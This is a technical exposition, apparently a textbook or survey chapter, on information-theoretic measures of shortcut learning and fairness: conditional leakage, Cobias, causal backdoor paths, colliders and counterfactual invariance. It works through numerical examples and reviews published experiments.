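Requiring a representation to reveal nothing about group membership can make it useless, even where privacy and parity coincide mathematically. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* gives a condition under which any representation with zero information about the sensitive variable also has zero information about the data. The running example of the birds meets this condition if the model's only input is the type of bird. Type and background are correlated, so any output that shifts the odds between the two types also shifts the odds between the two backgrounds. An output with no information about the background therefore has no information about the type of bird.

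## The measure: what a model reveals about the shortcut once the label is known

Because bird and background are correlated, requiring zero marginal leakage would rule out any accurate bird classifier. Conditional leakage avoids this by comparing only examples that share a label:

$$I(\hat{Y};Z|Y)=\sum_y p(y)\,I(\hat{Y};Z|Y=y)$$

Suppose an observer knows that a photograph shows a waterbird, and so that the background is water with probability 0.9. If seeing the model's output changes that probability, the output contains information about the background beyond what the type of bird provides. Conditional leakage is the average amount by which the output reduces uncertainty about the background once the type of bird is known.

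The same quantity has other names. Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, calls it a model's bias and applies it to protected attributes, spurious features and the source of the data. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, calls it separation violation, because the fairness criterion called separation holds when it is zero.

### Five predictors on the same data

The table gives both kinds of leakage, in bits, for five predictors in the running example, where label and background agree 90 percent of the time.

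| Predictor | Accuracy | Marginal leakage $I(\hat{Y};Z)$ | Conditional leakage $I(\hat{Y};Z\mid Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0.531 | 0 |
| Copies the background | 90% | 1 | 0.469 |
| Same answer for every picture | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong on a random 10% of pictures | 90% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Wrong on 40% of mismatched pictures, otherwise right | 96% | 0.673 | 0.145 |

The perfect predictor outputs the label, so someone who knows the label learns nothing new from the output. Its marginal leakage is still 0.531 bits, the whole of $I(Y;Z)$. By that measure it is worse than a predictor that gives the same answer for every picture, and worse than one that makes random mistakes, because the mistakes weaken the dependence between output and background. Training a model to minimise marginal leakage would therefore push it away from the right answers.

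Two of the predictors are 90 percent accurate. One makes mistakes unrelated to the background, so its conditional leakage is zero. The other is wrong on exactly the mismatched pictures, so its output removes all 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the background that remain once the label is known.

The last predictor is closer to a real network. Its 40 percent error rate on mismatched pictures is the rate Sagawa and colleagues found in the worst group on Waterbirds. Among waterbirds, its output is "waterbird" 96 percent of the time, which leaves 0.242 bits of uncertainty about the output. If the background is also known, the uncertainty is zero for water and 0.971 bits for land. Land backgrounds make up a tenth of the waterbird pictures, so the average uncertainty is 0.097 bits. The leakage is the drop from 0.242 to 0.097, which is 0.145 bits. It is the same for landbirds.

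A constant predictor has zero conditional leakage but isn't useful, so the measure needs an accuracy figure beside it. Xu pairs conditional leakage with $I(\hat{Y};Y)$, the information the prediction carries about the label.

Conditioning can also expose a dependence that marginal leakage does not detect. In *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020) simulated 1,000 cases, each with a numerical target and a group. They generated predictions near the true values, then shifted the true values by an amount that depended on the group. The predictions alone contained no information about the group, and they estimated marginal leakage at about zero on a scale from 0 to 1. But the gap between prediction and true value now differed between groups, so anyone who knew the true value could usually work out the group from the prediction.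 They estimated conditional leakage at 0.84.

### Cobias: the same measure on features

Seo and colleagues measure conditional leakage on a model's features $F$ instead of its predictions, and call the result Cobias:

$$\text{Cobias}=I(F;Z|Y)=I(F;Z,Y)-I(F;Y)$$

The right-hand side follows from the chain rule. Cobias conditions on $Y$ to block the causal graph's backdoor path from the background through the label to the features. Seo and colleagues also illustrate Cobias with a Venn diagram, as the overlap between features and background minus the part that also explains the label. The diagram works for the birds, but the subtracted part can be negative, as it is with the matching coins. Cobias is then larger than $I(F;Z)$, which a Venn diagram with ordinary areas cannot show.

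They prefer features to predictions because of an experiment on CelebA. They froze the features of a trained hair-colour classifier and refitted only the last layer on resampled data. Worst-group accuracy rose by 19 percentage points, so a measure that uses only predictions would have recorded a large improvement even though the features were as biased as before.

The data-processing inequality holds within each label, and the prediction depends only on the features, so

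$$I(\hat{Y};Z|Y)\le I(F;Z|Y).$$

Zero Cobias therefore guarantees zero conditional leakage in the predictions, but this leakage can also be zero when Cobias is high, because the last layer may not use the shortcut information in the features.

With ordinary training, Seo and colleagues report a Cobias of 0.482 on the Waterbirds test set. On CelebA, with sex as the shortcut variable, it was 0.435 for hair colour, 0.387 for pale skin and 0.126 for smiling. On FairFace, a collection of face photographs, it was 0.019 with age as the label and seven race groups as the shortcut variable. Their estimator uses natural logarithms, so these figures are presumably in nats.

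### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Conditional leakage describes a trained model on a given dataset, while two related quantities describe only the data. $I(Y;Z)$ measures the strength of the association between the label and the shortcut. $I(Y;Z|R)$ measures how much the shortcut adds about the label once the core features $R$, the ones a model is supposed to use, are known, and so how much an ideal learner would gain from using the shortcut.

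To see how $I(Y;Z|R)$ works, suppose the pictures are so blurred that the bird's shape indicates the right type only 80 percent of the time. The background still indicates it 90 percent of the time, and the two cues err independently given the label. With the shape alone, the uncertainty about the label is 0.722 bits. The two cues agree in 74 percent of the pictures ($0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1$), and their shared answer is then right 97.3 percent of the time, which leaves 0.179 bits. In the other 26 percent, the background is right 69.2 percent of the time, which leaves 0.890 bits. So

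$$I(Y;Z|R)=0.722-(0.74\times0.179+0.26\times0.890)=0.722-0.364=0.358\text{ bits.}$$

When the cues disagree, the better guess is always the label that the background indicates. The most accurate classifier on these data therefore makes the same predictions as one that uses only the background, and its conditional leakage is 0.469 bits. A better training algorithm would not reduce this leakage, because the shortcut is part of the best solution for these data.

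Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, use this quantity to define spurious features. They call a feature spurious if it adds information about the target beyond the core features during training but not during deployment. In the notation used here, $I(Y;Z|R)$ must be positive in training and zero in deployment.

Their own subject fits the definition well. They train models to predict, from a problem's numerical features, which of several optimisation algorithms will do best on it. Some of the algorithms only compare values, so stretching the scale of the values does not affect their performance. A model with all the features explained 85 percent of the variance in performance on ordinary test problems but only 23 percent on stretched ones. A model using only the features that stretching leaves unchanged explained 45 percent on both.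 The additional features therefore improved predictions on problems like those in training but made them worse on stretched ones.

The definition fits the standard image examples less well. In Waterbirds the bird determines the label, so if $R$ is everything visible about the bird, $I(Y;Z|R)$ is zero even in training and the background doesn't count as spurious. The definition also excludes some shortcuts whose correlation with the label reverses in deployment. Suppose the blurred pictures came with matching backgrounds 90 percent of the time in training and 10 percent in deployment. The background would be just as informative in deployment, at 0.358 bits, but a model that had learned to follow it would be wrong 90 percent of the time.

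A model can learn the shortcut even when $I(Y;Z|R)=0$. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, constructed data in which each input is a list of 300 numbers. One number, the core feature, equals the label exactly. Another, the shortcut, is ten times larger and agrees with the label 90 percent of the time. The rest are noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples in the usual way, and it classified all of them correctly. When they reversed the shortcut in the test data, so that it agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time, accuracy fell below 40 percent.

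Many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent on the usual loss tends towards the one that separates the classes with the smallest weights. The shortcut is a large feature, so it needs only a small weight. The model can therefore keep its weights small by using the shortcut for the 90 percent of examples where it works and fitting the remaining 10 percent through the noise. The noise is different in new data, so the model fails on new examples where the shortcut doesn't work.

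In *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024) split $I(Y;Z|R)$ into two parts. Unique information is what the background provides and the bird does not. Synergistic information appears only when the two are combined, as with the matching coins. On the skewed Waterbirds data, they estimated the unique information at 0.167 and the synergistic information at 0.018. On a balanced version, the estimates were 0.0001 and 0.023. Worst-group accuracy was 29.8 percent after training on the skewed data and 86.6 percent after training on the balanced data.

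The true values for these images are zero, because the bird determines the label and the background adds no information. The estimates are positive because the method first reduces each bird and each background to a cluster number, and the bird's cluster carried only about 0.006 of information about the label. The estimates therefore measure the information available in a crude encoding, which is a different quantity from the one in the definition, though it may still be relevant to a network that has not yet learned to tell the birds apart.

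### Why the strength of the association predicts difficulty poorly

Researchers often use $I(Y;Z)$ to describe how severe a shortcut problem is. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) argues that severity depends on how strong the association is, how easily a model can learn the shortcut, and how hard the intended task is. $I(Y;Z)$ depends only on the first. It is calculated from counts of annotations, so replacing every background with noise doesn't change it, even though the shortcut becomes useless. Covering the birds with noise doesn't change it either, even though a model then has little besides the background to use.

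Two datasets they built show this without any noise. Citybirds replaces the water and land backgrounds of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes. Animals vs. Plants asks whether a photograph shows an animal or a plant, with the continent (Asia or Europe) as the shortcut variable. Both have the same group sizes as Waterbirds, and therefore the same $I(Y;Z)$. But in Animals vs. Plants, the continent is hard to recognise from the photograph. A linear classifier on the features of a pretrained network predicted it no better than chance.

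Bell and colleagues propose a statistic that depends on the model:

$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group}\mid\text{ordinary model})}$$

The reweighted model has the same architecture, but its training gives more weight to examples from small groups, which penalises use of the shortcut. If this makes the worst group's true labels much more probable, the shortcut was a large part of the difficulty. $K$ was 1.32 for both Waterbirds and Citybirds and 0.22 for Animals vs. Plants. It rose when the researchers added noise to the birds and fell when they added it to the backgrounds, but it became less reliable when they corrupted the shortcut annotations.

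A high $I(Y;Z)$ does not show that a feature is a shortcut. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), which uses mutual information between features and labels to look for shortcuts in encrypted network traffic, notes that a high value can come from either a meaningful pattern or a spurious one.

Conditional leakage avoids these problems because it uses a trained model's outputs. If a network can't recognise the continent, its predictions can't depend on the continent, however strong the association in the data.

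A variant of this measure conditions on the core features instead of the label. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) study programs that choose a robot's actions from camera images. They quantify shortcut learning as the information that the action shares with a shortcut, such as background texture, once the core features, such as an object's shape and position, are known. For the blurred birds, a model that copies the background would score 0.827 bits on this variant, compared with 0.469 bits of conditional leakage.

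The two measures can disagree about whether a model uses a shortcut. Suppose gulls are easier to recognise than ducks and appear more often over water. A model that uses only the bird then makes fewer mistakes on water, so its output carries some information about the background even within the waterbird label, but none once the exact bird is known. Tong and colleagues' measure gives the more sensible answer here, but it requires a separate record of the core features, which ordinary image datasets lack, whereas the other measure needs only the label.

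### The ceiling on conditional leakage

The limit of 0.469 bits in the running example is one case of a general ceiling:

$$I(\hat{Y};Z|Y)=H(Z|Y)-H(Z|\hat{Y},Y)\le H(Z|Y)$$

The same ceiling applies to Cobias. The ceiling falls as the shortcut gets stronger, whereas a warning signal should rise. In the table, the first model copies the background, and the second is wrong on 40 percent of mismatched pictures and right on all others. "Share" is the leakage divided by the ceiling.

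| Agreement of label and background | $I(Y;Z)$ | Ceiling $H(Z\mid Y)$ | Copying model, bits | Share | Partly reliant model, bits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.236 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 1 | 0.145 | 0.31 |
| 95% | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 1 | 0.093 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.919 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.35 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | undefined |

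At 99 percent agreement, a model that relies entirely on the background has a score of only 0.081 bits. At 90 percent agreement, a model that relies partly on the background has a score of 0.145 bits, so someone comparing the raw scores would conclude that the second model is more biased.

An identity that Xu uses explains why this happens:

$$I(\hat{Y};Y)+I(\hat{Y};Z|Y)=I(\hat{Y};Y,Z)$$

The copying model's output always carries one bit of information about the label and background together. The formula attributes as much of that bit as possible to the label and counts only the rest as leakage. For the same model, the label's share is 0.531 bits and the leakage is 0.469 bits at 90 percent agreement, compared with 0.919 and 0.081 bits at 99 percent.

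At 100 percent agreement, every model scores zero. There are no waterbirds on land, so nothing in the data distinguishes a model that recognises birds from one that recognises water. Xu excludes this case from part of the analysis with an overlap condition, which requires every label value to occur with every value of $Z$ that occurs at all. A score of zero on data without overlap is not evidence that a model avoids the shortcut.

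The ceiling also contradicts a bound in Mehta's paper, which limits the error rate in the worst group to $H(Y|Z)+I(\hat{Y};Z|Y)$, measured in bits. At 99 percent agreement, both terms are 0.081 for the copying model, so its worst-group error should be at most about 16 percent. The actual error is 100 percent, because the model misclassifies every mismatched picture. Low conditional leakage on strongly skewed data therefore doesn't guarantee good accuracy in the worst group.

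### Dividing by the ceiling

One remedy is to report leakage as a share of its ceiling, as in the table. Steinberg and colleagues do this with

$$\frac{I(\hat{Y};Z|Y)}{H(Z|Y)},$$

which runs from 0 to 1. It equals 1 when prediction and label together determine the shortcut variable, so the copying model scores 1 at every level of agreement below 100 percent. At 100 percent the formula divides zero by zero. The partly reliant model still drifts a little, from 0.24 to 0.35, but far less than its raw score, which falls by a factor of eight.

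*Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (2021) also normalises by conditional entropy, and points out that this denominator depends only on the dataset. Normalising therefore never changes which of two models scores higher on the same data, but it matters when comparing results across datasets or across shortcut variables in one dataset.

The choice of denominator also matters. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) warn that raw mutual information is not on a common scale across fairness criteria, and suggest dividing it by the entropy of the model's output within each label, $H(\hat{Y}|Y)$. The result is the fraction of the variation in output that the shortcut variable accounts for. This fraction can be large even for a nearly perfect model. If a model misclassifies 1 percent of the mismatched pictures in the running example and makes no other mistakes, its leakage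 is 0.0033 bits. That is 29 percent of $H(\hat{Y}|Y)$, because all of its mistakes involve mismatched backgrounds, but only 0.7 percent of $H(Z|Y)$, because such rare mistakes reveal little about the background.

Monnier and colleagues also allow a separate weight for each label value, while conditional leakage weights labels by how common they are. Suppose 5 percent of patients have a disease, and a diagnostic model leaks 0.4 bits about sex among those patients and nothing among the others. Its conditional leakage is 0.02 bits, while equal weights would give 0.2 bits.

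Dividing the measure by its ceiling does not make up for having few mismatched pictures. If label and background agreed in 99 percent of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds, only about 48 would be mismatched. The measure and its ceiling would then both be small, and a few pictures could change their ratio considerably.

### Measuring on balanced data

The other remedy is to test the model on data where label and shortcut are independent. A model that copies an evenly split background then scores a full bit, whatever the agreement in its training data. Independence also gives

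$$I(\hat{Y};Z|Y)=I(\hat{Y};Z)+I(Y;Z|\hat{Y}),$$

so conditional leakage is at least as large as marginal leakage. On balanced data the perfect predictor scores zero on both, which removes the main objection to the marginal measure. But the marginal measure can still miss a good deal. The partly reliant model has 0.119 bits of marginal leakage on balanced data and 0.236 bits of conditional leakage.

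Seo and colleagues found a Cobias of 0.482 on Waterbirds, using a balanced test set of this kind. That is about 70 percent of the maximum, 0.693 nats. No model could have scored that high on the skewed training set, where the ceiling is 0.199 nats. For hair colour on CelebA, the ceiling depends on the mix of groups but can't exceed 0.693 nats, so a Cobias of 0.435 is at least 63 percent of it. With seven race groups, the ceiling for FairFace could be as high as 1.95 nats, and the score of 0.019 would then be about 1 percent of it. Seo and colleagues attribute this low score to the dataset's balanced racial composition. That is plausible, since a network has little to gain from using race if race is only weakly related to age. But the ceiling can't explain the low score, because balance raises the ceiling.

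Balanced data can be hard to get. The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 pictures, but only 56 show waterbirds on land. Balancing it by discarding pictures would leave 224, or 56 for each combination of bird and background. Giving more weight to the rare pictures keeps all the data, but the result then depends heavily on those 56. If label and shortcut agree completely, neither method works, and someone has to collect or construct the missing combinations.

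A balanced test works well for comparing how much models depend on a shortcut. It does not measure how much information a model will reveal in use, because that depends on how often the backgrounds match in users' pictures.

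## Backdoor paths: when conditioning on the label isolates the shortcut

Even a perfect bird classifier has marginal leakage, because birds and backgrounds go together. The causal graph that Seo and colleagues draw separates this unavoidable leakage from reliance on the background, by distinguishing a direct route from a backdoor path:

$$Z\to X\to F \qquad\text{and}\qquad Z\leftarrow C\to Y\to X\to F$$

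On the backdoor path, a context $C$, such as the location of a photo shoot, makes the background correlate with the label. Someone who learns that a picture has water in the background can infer a wetland, then a waterbird, and then the features that waterbirds usually produce. Training strengthens this association because it rewards features that carry information about the label.

Conditioning on $Y$ blocks the backdoor path, because $Y$ is the middle variable of the chain $C\to Y\to X$. Once we know that the bird is a waterbird, the location gives no further information about its appearance. The direct route doesn't pass through $Y$, so it stays open. If the graph is right, any information that $F$ and $Z$ still share within a label must come from the direct route.

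The general rule is the backdoor criterion, which Chiappa and Isaac (2019) explain in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*. The conditioning variables must block every backdoor path and must not include anything that the cause influences. Observing a cause is then as good as setting it:

$$P(F\mid Z=z,\,Y=y)=P(F\mid do(Z=z),\,Y=y)$$

Here $do(Z=z)$ means setting the background to $z$, for example by pasting a new one into the picture. The partly reliant model from the running example recognises every waterbird on water but only 60 percent of those on land. Under Seo and colleagues' graph, changing the background from water to land would cause that 40-point drop.

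Conditional leakage does not measure the size of this effect directly, because the same 40-point drop gives 0.145 bits at 90 percent agreement and 0.236 bits on balanced data.

### What the graph assumes

The argument assumes that the label causes the input and that conditioning on the label blocks every backdoor path. It doesn't depend on the particular context in Seo and colleagues' graph. In the running example, the non-causal path from background to picture passes through $Y$, so conditioning on $Y$ blocks it, whether the example arose from matching backgrounds to birds, from a shared location or from a curator's selection.

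A common cause that bypasses the label is more troublesome. Suppose two photographers sign their pictures, and each takes half of the pictures of each type of bird. One works mostly at lakes and has water in 80 percent of the backgrounds, while the other works mostly in forests and has water in 20 percent. Features that record only the signature then carry $1-0.722=0.278$ bits about the background within each type of bird, although replacing the background would leave them unchanged. Conditioning on $Y$ doesn't block the path $Z\leftarrow\text{photographer}\to X\to F$, because the path doesn't pass through $Y$. The network does use a shortcut here, but it is the signature, and the measure wrongly attributes it to the background.

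Conditioning can also open a path even though the label causes the input. Suppose a patient's region affects both the hospital's scanner $Z$ and the risk of a disease $Y$, while age affects both the risk of disease and the appearance of the scan:

$$Z\leftarrow\text{region}\to Y\leftarrow\text{age}\to X\to F$$

The disease is a collider on this path. A patient who has the disease despite living in a low-risk region is more likely to be old, so among patients with the disease, features that reflect only age carry information about the scanner. Conditioning on age as well would block the path. Chiappa and Isaac give an abstract graph with the same problem, in which conditioning on one variable blocks two paths and opens another.

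Finally, the graph has no arrow from $Z$ to $Y$. If the shortcut variable does affect the label, then the path $Z\to Y\to X\to F$ carries part of its effect on the features, and conditioning on $Y$ removes that part from the measure.

### When the label is an effect

Many tasks instead involve predicting an effect from its causes. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak et al., 2025) gives the example of predicting death when disease and injury can each be fatal. Even if the two are unrelated among patients in general, a patient who died without an injury is more likely to have been ill.

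A toy version makes it possible to calculate the size of the problem. Let $X$ record serious disease and $Z$ severe wounds, as independent fair bits, and suppose that a patient dies if either is present, so $Y=X \text{ OR } Z$. A predictor uses only the disease, so $\hat{Y}=X$. It has no access to the wounds, and $I(\hat{Y};Z)=0$. The conditional leakage is different:

1. A quarter of patients survive. They have neither disease nor wounds, so there is nothing left to learn about $Z$, and the leakage among them is zero.
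2. Three quarters die. The possible combinations are disease alone, wounds alone and both, each with probability one third. Two thirds of the dead therefore have wounds, which leaves $H(Z|Y=1)=0.918$ bits of uncertainty.
3. When the predictor's output is 1, which happens for two thirds of the dead, wounds are present half the time, and the uncertainty is 1 bit. When the output is 0, wounds must have caused the death, and the uncertainty is zero. The average is 0.667 bits.
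4. Among the dead, the output therefore removes $0.918-0.667=0.252$ bits of uncertainty about wounds. Averaging over all patients gives

$$I(\hat{Y};Z|Y)=\tfrac14\times 0+\tfrac34\times 0.252=0.19\text{ bits.}$$

This is more than the 0.145 bits of the bird classifier, which partly relies on its shortcut, even though the predictor here ignores $Z$. The label is a collider, $X\to Y\leftarrow Z$, and conditioning on it creates the association. A second predictor that sees both bits and outputs $X \text{ OR } Z$ is always right and has zero conditional leakage, but its marginal leakage is 0.311 bits. Marginal leakage therefore correctly identifies which predictor uses the wounds, while conditional leakage identifies the wrong one.

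The 0.19 bits reflect a real difference in error rates. The disease-only predictor catches every death among patients without wounds but only half of the deaths among patients with them. It misses the other half because it ignores wounds, so the score is a false alarm only if one reads it as evidence that the predictor relies on $Z$.

A collider among a model's inputs can cause a different problem. Chiappa and Isaac imagine a music degree with a test at the start and another at the end. Aptitude $M$ raises both scores, but discrimination lowers women's first score. The final score $Y$ is independent of gender $A$ because the first score $X$ is a collider and blocks the path $A\to X\leftarrow M\to Y$, but a prediction of the final score from the first score alone depends on gender. In the simplest version of their linear model, $X=A+M$ and $Y=M$, where $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $A$ and $M$ have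 the same variance. The best linear prediction is then $\hat{Y}=(A+M)/2$. Anyone who knows the final score can work out the person's gender from this prediction, so the conditional leakage is one bit if the groups are equal in size. A predictor that also receives gender can subtract it, recover $M$ exactly and reduce the conditional leakage to zero.

### Which independence a shortcut-proof model must satisfy

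Whether to condition on the label thus depends on how the data arose. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) turn this into a theorem in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They start from a kind of stress test that changes an irrelevant part of the input and checks whether the prediction changes. Let $X(z)$ be the input that would have occurred if the shortcut variable had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

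$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, apart from cases with zero probability. For the birds, this means that the model gives the same answer for the same bird on any background.

Ordinary data contain only one version of each input, so nobody can check this definition directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive statistical independences that every invariant predictor must satisfy. Their Theorem 3.2 covers three situations:

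| How the data arose | Leakage that must be zero |
|---|---|
| The label causes the input | $I(\hat{Y};Z\mid Y)$ |
| The input causes the label; label and shortcut may share a common cause, but there is no selection | $I(\hat{Y};Z)$ |
| The input causes the label; selection may link label and shortcut, but they have no common cause, and the association is "purely spurious" | $I(\hat{Y};Z\mid Y)$ |

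The proof uses $X_{\perp Z}$, the part of the input that $Z$ does not influence. An invariant predictor can depend only on this part. When the label causes the input, as when a reviewer's opinion of a film determines the text of the review, every route between $X_{\perp Z}$ and $Z$ passes through the label, and conditioning on the label blocks it.

Predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful runs in the causal direction, because readers judge helpfulness from the text. Veitch and colleagues suggest that book reviewers may be more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and that book reviews may also get more helpfulness votes. The type of product, $U$, is then a common cause of sentiment and helpfulness. The label is a collider on the path $X_{\perp Z}\to Y\leftarrow U\to Z$, so the path is blocked unless we condition on the label. The toy example with disease and wounds also belongs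 in this row of the table, although it has no common cause.

The advice reverses again when cases are selected into the dataset. If a case is included only when some condition $S$ holds, and $S$ depends on both the label and the shortcut, the path is $X_{\perp Z}\to Y\to S\leftarrow Z$. Using the dataset means conditioning on $S$, which opens the path at $S$, but also conditioning on $Y$ closes the path.

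This last case also requires the association to be purely spurious, which Veitch and colleagues define as $Y$ being independent of $X$ given $X_{\perp Z}$ and $Z$. The idea is that $X_{\perp Z}$ would be enough to predict the label without the non-causal association. Read literally, though, the definition is too weak. If the input in the toy example consists of both bits, then $X_{\perp Z}$ is the disease bit, and the definition is satisfied because disease and wounds together determine death. There is neither selection nor a common cause, yet the invariant predictor has 0.19 bits of conditional leakage. The result needs the stronger assumption that $Z$ has no effect on the label.

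When $Z$ is a sensitive variable, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a decision about a person would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. Veitch and colleagues point out that this requirement implies statistical parity in some causal structures and separation in others. They leave open whether choosing between the two criteria based on the causal structure is ethically sound.

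They also connect invariance to performance on new data. When the causal relationships and the frequency of each label stay the same but the strength of the confounding or selection changes, the invariant predictor that does best on the training data is also the best invariant predictor on the new data, under conditions similar to those in the table. It is not always the best predictor overall. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that is more helpful, but an invariant predictor has to ignore that detail because sentiment influenced it.

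### Independence without invariance

The independences are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. One reason is that they constrain only how often each answer occurs within a group of cases, so individual answers can still depend on the shortcut. Suppose a bird classifier is right on every sharp picture. On the fifth of pictures that are blurred, it answers "waterbird" if the bird faces left on water or right on land, and "landbird" otherwise. If blur and direction are unrelated to bird and background, and half the birds face each way, the classifier is 90 percent accurate for each type of bird on each background. Its conditional leakage is therefore zero, but changing the background would reverse its answer on every blurred picture.

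A classifier that errs on a random 10 percent of pictures produces the same joint distribution of label, background and prediction as the first network, so no measure computed from those three variables can distinguish the two. Measuring the features might help, since the first network has to represent the background before combining it with the bird's direction.

According to Veitch and colleagues, the gap may also arise because the training data lack some values of $Z$, or because the graph omits a common cause of $Z$ and the input.

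Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, work out how large the gap can be when both the shortcut and the prediction are binary. Applied to waterbirds, their argument sorts the birds into four kinds: those the model gets right on both backgrounds, those it gets wrong on both, those it gets right only on water, and those it gets right only on land. The data reveal the error rate on each background but not how many birds are of each kind. If the error rates are $e_1$ on water and $e_2$ on land, both at most one half, and the label blocks all backdoor paths, then

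$$|e_1-e_2|\;\le\; P(\text{changing the background changes the prediction})\;\le\; e_1+e_2.$$

Zero conditional leakage means that $e_1=e_2$, so the lower limit is zero. It doesn't affect the upper limit, which depends on accuracy and is lower for more accurate models. With a 10 percent error rate on both backgrounds, anywhere from none to 20 percent of the predictions could change, and the classifier with the blurred pictures is at the upper end. With 50 percent error rates, any share of them could change, from none to all. This is why Fawkes and Evans can prove that independence alone puts no limit on how often a prediction would change.

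They also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is invariant only if it uses nothing that $Z$ influences. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible models. They note that if a person's sex influences everything recorded about them, then in almost all such models only a constant prediction is counterfactually fair.

The exceptions have zero volume but may still matter in practice. In one that Fawkes and Evans construct, $Z$ adds either 0 or 2 to a number, and the predictor checks only whether the number is odd or even. A photograph treated as a single variable is similar, because the background affects the whole picture but can leave the bird's pixels unchanged. Treating the bird's pixels as separate variables avoids this problem, since the background doesn't influence them.

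### Matching the training penalty to the causal structure

Veitch and colleagues tested whether enforcing the right independence brings a model closer to invariance in practice. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, adding to its training objective a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is zero when they are identical. The marginal version of the penalty compares predictions for $Z=0$ with predictions for $Z=1$. The conditional version makes this comparison separately for each label and adds the results.

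Their cleanest experiment used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, with the review score as the label. They randomly assigned each review a binary value $Z$ and changed common words to match, for example replacing "the" with "thexxxxx" when $Z=1$. In the training data, $Z$ agreed with the label only 30 percent of the time, so the altered words were a useful cue. Because the researchers had created the cue, they could produce the other version of any review and check whether the prediction changed.

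The score causes the text, so under the theorem, the conditional penalty is the appropriate one. It reduced the share of predictions that changed to 1.4 percent, compared with 2.8 percent at best for the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty also made the model less sensitive to the altered words, but it considerably reduced accuracy.

Perfect parity limits accuracy because it requires the model to predict a high score equally often in both groups. If scores and coins are both evenly split and agree 30 percent of the time, then 30 percent of reviews with $Z=1$ have a high score, compared with 70 percent of those with $Z=0$. To make the rates of high predictions equal, the two rates would have to move by a total of 40 points. Each group contains half the reviews, so at least 20 percent of all predictions would be wrong, and even a model that could read every score perfectly from the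 text would be at most 80 percent accurate.

In other experiments, they used the star rating of a review as a stand-in for its sentiment $Z$. They built one dataset where the input causes the label and another where the label causes the input:

- The causal task was to predict whether a review had many votes for helpfulness. The researchers set different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews in order to control the association.
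- The anti-causal task was to predict whether the product carried the category tag "Clothing". They controlled the association by selecting reviews.

The stress test replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to these changes in both datasets. On the anti-causal data, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive than it was with no penalty.

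They then varied how often label and sentiment agreed in the test data, from 30 percent, as in the training data, to 80 percent. Models without a penalty became much less accurate as agreement rose, and fell below chance on the causal task at 80 percent. Models with the matching penalty held up best on the shifted data. They were somewhat less accurate on data like those in training, because they did not rely on a cue that worked there.

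A final experiment used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Second sentences with words like "not" are much more likely to be contradictions. Annotators wrote the second sentences to fit a given label, so the task is anti-causal. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst group and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every pair, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

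These results support the practical advice more strongly than the theory alone would. But swapping adjectives changes a review's sentiment only roughly, and the researchers created or adjusted most of the associations themselves, so they knew the causal structure in advance.

### Choosing whether to condition in medical audits

People who audit medical datasets rarely have that advantage. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) look for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model. They measure an attribute's utility (the information it shares with the diagnosis) and its detectability (how well a network can recover it from the image). An attribute that scores high on both is a risk unless it is legitimately relevant to the diagnosis.

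They assume that the diagnosis affects the image and not the reverse, so they measure detectability as $I(\hat{Z};Z|Y)$, where $\hat{Z}$ is the network's prediction of the attribute. To show why conditioning matters, they left skin images unchanged and randomly assigned each one an "artifact" label that correlated with malignancy. When the correlation was strong enough, networks predicted the label well above chance because they could detect malignancy and use it to predict the label. The unconditioned score therefore wrongly indicated a visible artifact. Every confidence interval for the conditional measure included zero, consistent with there being no artifact in the images.

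Another experiment tested whether conditioning hid real artifacts by adding random noise of varying strength to images. At standard deviations of 0.05 and above, networks detected the noise almost perfectly, and the conditional measure was at least 0.997 out of a maximum of 1. At 0.01, detection was weaker and the measure fell to 0.05, though a statistical test still flagged the noise. At 0.001, detection and the measure were both about as low as with no noise.

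The test flagged 32 of 36 combinations of artifact and strength of association as visible. The other four all involved mild image compression, which had almost no effect on diagnostic models. Among the original attributes of HAM10000, a collection of skin images from two sites, the method ranked data source as the greatest concern, followed by skin colour, rulers and ink markings.

Drenkow and colleagues extended the method to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT, where they could no longer assume the direction of causation between the input and the label. They condition on the label when it causes the input, but not when the input causes the label, because the label would then be a collider, as in their example of disease and wounds.

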